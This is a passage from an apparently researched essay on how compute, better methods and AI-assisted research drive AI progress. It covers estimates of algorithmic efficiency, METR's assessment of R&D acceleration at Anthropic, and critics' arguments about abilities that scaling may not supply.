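The central estimate implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute over the nine years to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew by roughly ten orders of magnitude, six of which came from the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using their fitted formulas directly, and this too gave compute the larger share, though only weakly. Compute's share seemed to grow over the period.

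The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding a yearly rate. No two models in Ho and colleagues' data differed in efficiency by nearly that much, and they warned against taking the figure too literally. They also tried formulas in which better methods change the exponents a and b instead of giving the same proportional improvement to models of every size. These formulas fitted the data nearly as well, which matters because a method that changes an exponent becomes more valuable as training runs grow.

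### Methods that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, because their effects partly overlapped.

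Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They then trained a range of models to see whether any improvement had a larger effect in larger training runs.

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. The transformer, which replaced them, can look back directly at any earlier part of the passage. Its advantage grew as runs got larger, because its loss fell more steeply with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

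Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023 training runs. They also added the gain from replacing OpenAI's recommended split of compute between model size and data with DeepMind's.

| Change in method | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
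| Changes worth about the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over the same time. A university group with a few chips would have gained little from the changes that greatly helped large companies.

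The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in either slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found to be the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. It adds that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

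Because some methods help more at larger scales, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, and better data on past models would not solve this problem. Suppose a developer keeps the same modern design for several years and only makes its training runs bigger. The design is a "mixture of experts" transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because transformers benefit more from larger runs. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the design had not changed.

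### Dividing the credit

Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a developer goes from a run of 10^20 FLOP with the old method to a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new one. The new model is as good as the old method would have made it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 400,000-fold. How much of that came from the method depends on the order in which you imagine the changes:

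| Order of the changes | Credit to the method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| New method, then more compute | 1.1 | about 364,000 |
| More compute, then new method | 4 | 100,000 |

Both rows multiply to 400,000, and neither is the correct one. Most of the method's benefit depended on the developer also having the chips. A company with ten times as many chips but no new ideas would not have got that benefit, and a researcher with the method but only one chip would have got very little of it.

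This also makes good ideas harder to find. A researcher who tried the method at 10^20 FLOP would see a 10% saving and might drop it for one that looked better in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. Only someone willing to pay for a large run would discover those methods.

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wants to know whether methods would keep improving quickly if the supply of chips stopped growing. A company might train one model with 10^25 FLOP and another a year later with 3 × 10^25. If it calculates that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, it would report that its methods improved about 3.3-fold. But part of that gain may depend on the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company should also train a model with the new methods and only 10^25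 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the methods improved 2.5-fold at constant compute.

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why Davidson expects the distortion to be modest when a company compares recipes that are only months apart. Training runs may grow threefold between one model and the next, but they grow by many orders of magnitude in comparisons that span a decade, like the one with LSTMs. His view depends on a guess about how companies make these measurements, and he has asked them to publish the figures for constant compute.

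### Experiments need chips too

Even a method that works equally well at every scale usually takes compute to discover. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea helps, and most ideas don't, which is why experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how people and chips combine:

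rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times as many chips and the same number of researchers, it would be 2.8 times as fast, and with ten times as many of both, it would be ten times as fast. Tadepalli wants the equation to show that ideas and the chips to test them on are of little use without each other. Nobody has measured the exponents precisely, so the equation is best taken as an illustration.

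If this is roughly right, some of the progress that the earlier estimates credit to methods is indirectly due to compute. Developers' stocks of chips for experiments grew alongside their training runs. Researchers with only the chips of 2012 might have thought of the transformer, but they could not have tested it on anything like the same scale.

### Hiring AI researchers with chips

In all of these calculations, people supply the ideas. The most serious argument for brute force is that a company could instead use its chips to run thousands of automated researchers to look for whatever methods AGI still needs.

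The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

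METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of the company's best models on this index, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

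The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

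METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the speed-up, not of all progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI would account for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of Anthropic's current progress. People and ordinary growth in compute would account for the rest.

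Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them.

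Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. It applies whether the company observes such progress or only expects it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold with its mid-July models. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

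### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, thinks that Anthropic may simply have caught up with something OpenAI did earlier. When OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in 2024, the frontier went from gaining about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount.

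Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the two speedups did not compound to make the frontier move four times as fast. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when it could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted a year or so after OpenAI did.

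This explanation uses public data and doesn't assume a new kind of cause. It also fits METR's judgement that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic didn't expand this kind of training until later.

Anthropic's earlier pace is another difficulty. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's chart as showing a recent pace of about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15, the same as the industry's pace after reasoning models arrived. If the two versions of the index use similar scales, Anthropic was already improving at that faster pace before its own break.

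dprkay also redrew the trend with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's previous ones. The data fitted this well too, with progress 1.63 times as fast as before on top of the jump. A bigger model would then explain part of the change, though not all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says something similar about the public models, which on their own could show a single step and no lasting acceleration. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

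Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers but thinks METR overstated AI's contribution. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. METR's finding about compute concerned training, so compute for experiments could also have grown faster. He calculates that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The equation above gives a rough version of the argument. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI.

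Anthropic's total compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, so Tadepalli's assumption is plausible. But experiments can explain an acceleration only if the compute used on them grew faster than in earlier years, and Anthropic has not published those figures. If Tadepalli is right, ordinary chips contributed more than METR's summary suggests.

The explanations imply different results in 2027. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic should continue at its new pace, as OpenAI did after 2024, and not speed up much more. If AI research is the main cause, each better model should speed up the work on the next, unless something else holds it back.

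### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that doubling progress requires a much larger increase in research, because research is only one driver of progress. She works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from larger training runs and about 3 from better methods. Doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or about 114-fold (10.7 × 10.7). If training runs still grow only 3.6-fold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of about 32, which is roughly three years of progress in methods at the old rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the speed-up and its cause.

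Making progress in methods two to three times as fast would take more than two to three times as much labour, because experiments also need compute. Cotra assumes labour and compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and this speed-up would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

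Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from its internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. Earlier figures were lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a survey of 130 research staff in March 2026, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic's engineers were also writing eight times as many lines of code a day, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and it is hard to know what they would have achieved without it. Cotra's calculation also depends on METR's estimate being right, so the agreement between the two figures only mildly supports either.

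### Whether chips will hold the AI researchers back

If AI systems took over the research, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers how much evidence METR's findings provide about this constraint. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute accelerates too. Davidson thinks this is little evidence for or against a more moderate view, that a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up only once progress reached several times today's pace.

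The table shows why present evidence is not enough to decide between the moderate view and Cotra's. In the middle column, progress in methods grows with the square root of research labour. In the last column, a fifth of the work (an invented figure) consists of experiments that more labour can't speed up, so progress can never be more than five times as fast.

| Research labour multiplied by | Progress under the square-root rule | Progress with a ceiling of five |
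|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast | 3.6 times as fast |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.0 |

At a tenfold increase in labour, about where Cotra thinks Anthropic is, the two rules give nearly the same answer, but their answers differ enormously if AI labour grows another thousandfold. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson therefore changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly. He adds that if much progress depends on methods that work only in larger training runs, progress could slow when the runs stop growing, however good the AI researchers are.

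Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would speed up without any increase in human labour or compute. They describe each link in the process by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Let s be the effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, c the effect of better methods on AI ability, and r the effect of AI ability on discovery. Progress accelerates without further help if

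s + c × r > 1.

In most industries s is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. AI adds the second term, because better methods produce better AI systems, which then find more methods. If s were 0.4 and c were 0.5, an r of 0.8 would give a total of 0.8, and progress would gradually slow. An r of 1.4 would give 1.1, and progress would accelerate. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower r, so progress that accelerated at first could later slow down.

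Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports, they estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so this was not yet happening. They published this in September, before METR's assessment, and stressed that the data were poor and the gain per point seemed to be rising.

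The newer reports from Anthropic's staff do not clearly change the result. At the recent pace, scores rise by 29 points a year. If AI had gone from no help to a twelvefold speed-up during a rise of that size, the gain would also be about 9% per point. This calculation assumes that the two indices are comparable and that the staff's impressions are accurate, so the true figure could be above or below 15%.

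### Whether this counts as compute alone

Anthropic's acceleration does not show what compute can do alone. Its researchers still direct the work, it has added staff and chips, and METR estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the company's current progress. The AI systems that help with the research also build on decades of human ideas, including the transformer and the training methods that turned text predictors into agents.

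Fully automating AI research would change part of this, because a company could then get new ideas by buying chips. But it would first need a model good enough to do the research. A hyperscaler with ten million chips and no such model would have to rent or copy someone else's, so it would need today's best AI systems as well as compute.

The acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would also weaken the link between chips and AGI in one respect, because it happens with a fixed stock of chips. A company would need enough chips to start it, but AI systems could then make rapid progress without more. If experiments are the main limit, however, the AI systems would have ideas faster than they could test them, and the pace of progress would depend on how quickly the company could add chips.

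## Abilities that critics say scale cannot supply

AI systems can take over the search for new methods only if they have every ability that work requires. Several well-known critics each name an essential ability that they think today's models lack and larger training runs would not produce. Some of these critics also offered a test or a prediction, so their claims can be checked against the models of late 2026.

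### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

In his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. He also thought the laws were only observed regularities that might one day stop holding.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. His main example was xAI's Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. It generated a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it could not label the parts of a bicycle. He expected longer reasoning to help with mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, but not to work well in the open-ended real world.

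Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, suggest that mathematics and programming might be special because they come with ready-made abstractions, such as formal rules and data types, that a model can learn to recombine. Most other fields lack these, so a model learns the vocabulary and facts without the underlying structure. They propose writing that structure down, for example as networks of linked medical facts, and using it to train small specialist models.

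The title of Marcus's 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong as a prediction, because the models that have improved so much since then are still deep neural networks. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to explain as the recall of familiar patterns, because nobody had proved it before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Google's models have also begun proving new results.

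Marcus's narrower claim, that pretraining alone was running into trouble, held for about two years. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* recounts reports from OpenAI employees that the company's next big model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. The company's pretraining loss then barely improved until 2026, when it began to fall quickly again.

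It is too early to say whether he was right that longer reasoning works only where answers can be verified. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are neither mathematics nor programming, but a computer can still check whether the player has won. There is no comparable test of whether a model gives good advice about a lawsuit or a business.

His complaint about unreliability is too vague to test because he never said what error rate would satisfy him. He could fairly point out that Claude Opus 5.5 still fails about 40% of Amazon's very long tasks, but the same complaint could be made about any system that makes mistakes.

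### Models of the physical world and planning

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who mocked Marcus in 2022, writing that AI was not hitting a wall. LeCun himself objects to language models, but not to deep learning. He thinks intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works, which an agent can use to predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one. He would train such a model mainly on video, to predict the important features of what comes next and ignore the details.

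LeCun gave an unusually clear test in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought this was so obvious that no text explains it, and that no model trained only on text, however large, would ever learn it. His prediction failed within a year or so, when ChatGPT could answer such questions.

He also had a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a model gets through n tokens without one with probability

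(1 − e)^n.

If a model made one fatal mistake per 1,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now reason successfully over more than 10,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but current models often notice their errors and go back to fix them.

The physical part of LeCun's case has held up better, or at least nobody has refuted it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), credits LeCun with observing that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever said in 2025 that teaching a real-world robot to learn new skills as quickly as a person seemed "very out of reach". Astra had to plan and work out unfamiliar rules to succeed at ARC-AGI-3, but the games are coloured grids on a screen. Bauschard counted this kind of symbolic world modelling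 among Astra's major advances, but found no public evidence of robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

### Learning after deployment

Continual learning is the ability to keep what one learns from experience. It makes a new employee much more useful after six months than on the first day. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so everything it learns during a conversation has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia.

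The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the model's parameters while it works. According to *When Memories Get Good*, this usually either causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old abilities, or limits the developer to tiny updates from the little useful data that one job provides. The essay predicts that developers will manage without a breakthrough by giving models long context windows, good summaries and detailed notes.

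A context window of 500 pages, at 500 words a page, holds 250,000 words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day would fill it in just over eight days, so a model would have to rely heavily on summaries to keep track of longer periods.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning a central topic in June 2025, when he called the lack of it a "huge huge problem". According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he expected nobody to solve it within the next few years, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more hopeful that August.

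In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close, because the system would pick up such skills on the job. *Large language models are general but not that general* similarly observes that developers add many skills one at a time, while people generalise to far more tasks from much less practice.

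The best direct test of learning from practice comes from Epoch AI, which has models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times and measures how much they improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially, gaining almost as much from practice as people do. The critics were right about earlier models, which learned little.

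Epoch AI can't retrain Google's or Anthropic's models, so the models presumably carried lessons from one game to the next as text. *When Memories Get Good* describes this workaround, which seems to be enough for ten board games. It may not be enough for a year in a job, where the lessons are more numerous and harder to put into words. The period covered by Patel's forecast hasn't ended, and whether the forecast proves wrong will partly depend on whether good note-taking counts as a solution.

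### Generalising from few examples

Sutskever's doubts matter more because he did much to persuade the field to scale. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not believe 100 times the scale would transform everything.

He thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who does very well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Models, he said, are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This might explain why a model could do so well on hard tests and yet, when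 asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

Sutskever concluded that humans probably have a better learning method in general than AI models do, not just a head start from evolution. He accepted that evolution explains why people learn vision and movement quickly, since these mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them.

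Sutskever would not say in public what he thinks the method is, but part of his answer involved a "value function", an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a checker scores the finished solution. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as a value function for people. He cited a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever did not think a value function was the whole answer, since he said a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

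Ilya Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A few days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he qualified this, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing. Sustained progress could have disproved the original forecast, but it can hardly disprove the revised one, because any remaining weakness could be the important thing.

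Sutskever's comparison between models and people covers learning both during and after training, but the evidence since then supports him only on the first stage. Models still need thousands of times as much text during training as a person does. After training, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on nearly every level of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, is a bet on his diagnosis. He argued that important ideas had needed few chips, since AlexNet used two and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and it has since sought more money and chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported the Nvidia deal in July. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language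 model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion.

### "AI scaling myths"

In *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether past gains were any guide to the future and concluded that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They did not name a specific ability that scaling could not supply.

Critics gave three main reasons for doubting that scale would be enough. First, they thought people had misread the scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss (its error in predicting text) rather than its abilities. There is still no formula that predicts abilities from loss. Second, they saw signs that developers had already reached the limit of high-quality training data. If so, the limit did not stop OpenAI's loss from falling unusually fast two years later. Third, they saw strong commercial pressure for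 smaller models. That pressure was real, but Anthropic still introduced Claude Mythos, a larger family than any it had released before.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that scale alone will not produce AGI is nearly impossible to test, because no leading developer has tried scaling alone. Every company changes its methods as it grows, so even if AGI arrived tomorrow, they could truthfully say that scale had not produced it alone. The subtitle of their essay, listed on their page *AI hype*, is "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That prediction can't be proved wrong either, because it gives no date.

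They also distrusted forecasts from inside the industry. In a passage that jsr6720 quotes in *AI Hype machine*, they noted that Sutskever had a reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and a reason to talk it down once he ran a company with far less capital. These incentives are a good reason to discount his testimony in both periods, though they do not show which view was wrong. Marcus could also cite Elon Musk, who predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

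### An extrapolation to 90%

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, estimates how much compute AGI would take, which most critics do not do. He treated a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, as a stand-in for AGI. He drew an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1, and used a figure from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law to set how fast the gains shrink.

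The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10^25. Around 10^25 FLOP, it rises at a rate of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, but this rate falls to about 3 points by 10^26 FLOP and to less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concluded that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

Several of his inputs look wrong.

| Quantity | Shukla's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
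| Compute used to train Llama 3 70B | 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24, from 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens |
| Exponent linking loss to compute | 0.34 | 0.15 with DeepMind's constants |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 54%, implied by 0.34 | 30% |
| Highest score the curve can reach | About 95% | About 99%, from adding up his own returns |

The exponent matters most. In DeepMind's formula, 0.34 describes how loss falls as the model gets larger, but Shukla applied it to compute. Loss falls much more slowly with compute, because a developer has to divide the compute between a larger model and more data. A developer would need about 160 times the compute to reduce loss as much as his exponent implies for a tenfold increase. With the right exponent, the curve would be flatter and would level off much later than the point where he puts the "wall".

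The curve also fails on a model that Shukla could have checked. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, for which the curve predicts a score between 90% and 95%, but Meta reported about 73%. Claude 4.1 scored higher, apparently with less compute, so something other than compute made much of the difference. However, Anthropic has not published Claude 4.1's compute, and Shukla's figure is a guess.

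Shukla's stand-in for AGI is a bigger problem than his arithmetic. He estimates that AGI needs 10^25 FLOP of compute, the same amount he estimates for Claude 4.1. His curve therefore implies that a model already on sale was roughly an AGI, which he plainly does not believe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% on MMLU-Pro in late 2025, and Grok 4 used 50 times the compute he says AGI requires.

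Scores on any test with a maximum level off as models approach it, because few questions remain that the models get wrong. This flattening doesn't show what the models can do beyond the test. A language model found a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, within a year of Shukla's claim that such models can only "fetch" what people have already worked out.

### The AAAI survey

For a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked researchers how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds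 that 53% were in North America.

The report, which has 24 authors, lists much the same weaknesses as the individual critics do, including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and memory for particular events. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes one contributor, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who complained that no other kind of effort had matched the vast investment in scaling.

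The survey question covered all current approaches, although journalists often present the result as a verdict on language models. It did not specify how much a method could change and still count as current. A respondent who expected AGI by 2030 through some new training technique could have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction. So the survey is not a forecast that AGI is far away, and rapid progress from new methods would not prove the majority wrong.

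The 475 respondents chose to answer and were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about four points, does not apply to the 76% figure. Few are likely to have worked at frontier developers, whose staff know more about unreleased models but have more reason to be optimistic. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were just beginning to appear.

Opinion may have changed since then. The report team returned to the subject in a video discussion that December, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), but a panel discussion does not measure what the field thinks. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still relied on the 2023 survey of AI researchers as the most recent large one. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before,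 and they note that rewording the question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Expert opinion is good evidence that the sufficiency of scaling was disputed in early 2025, but it is so unstable that it is weak evidence about who was right.

### Did scale or new methods close the gaps?

Defenders of scaling reply that models keep overcoming the barriers critics name. The newsletter Interconnects applied this argument to continual learning, claiming that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get learning that is indistinguishable from a person's. Epoch AI's board-game results are the best evidence so far that this could be right.

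Marcus had already answered this kind of argument in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, where he complained that the industry had quietly replaced one scaling law with three, for pretraining, later training and longer thinking. If scaling first meant bigger pretraining runs and now means whatever works, its success is weak evidence for the original claim.

Who is right depends on the gap.

| Gap that narrowed or closed | What probably closed it |
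|---|---|
| Common sense about everyday objects | Mostly more pretraining on text |
| Long reasoning without fatal errors | Reinforcement learning, which taught models to use longer thinking |
| Unfamiliar games | Better models, and a set-up that preserved their reasoning between moves |
| Improvement over ten board games | Unclear, since Google and Anthropic changed both scale and methods |

Only the first row shows a clear success for scaling a fixed recipe. The others support the critics' view that new methods were necessary, though not the methods most critics had asked for. Developers got language models to reason at length by keeping the same broad kind of network and finding new ways to train and run it that could make use of more compute. They did not need hand-built abstractions or a world model trained on video. Sutskever said of such cases that it becomes "a little bit ambiguous"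 whether to call them scaling or simply a better use of resources.

The defenders' record of past successes is also a weaker guide to the future than it looks. Progress on an ability is only visible if there is a test for it, and developers work hardest on abilities they can test. Learning a job over several years, or coping with an unfamiliar kitchen, has no benchmark as convenient as a mathematics exam. Existing tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
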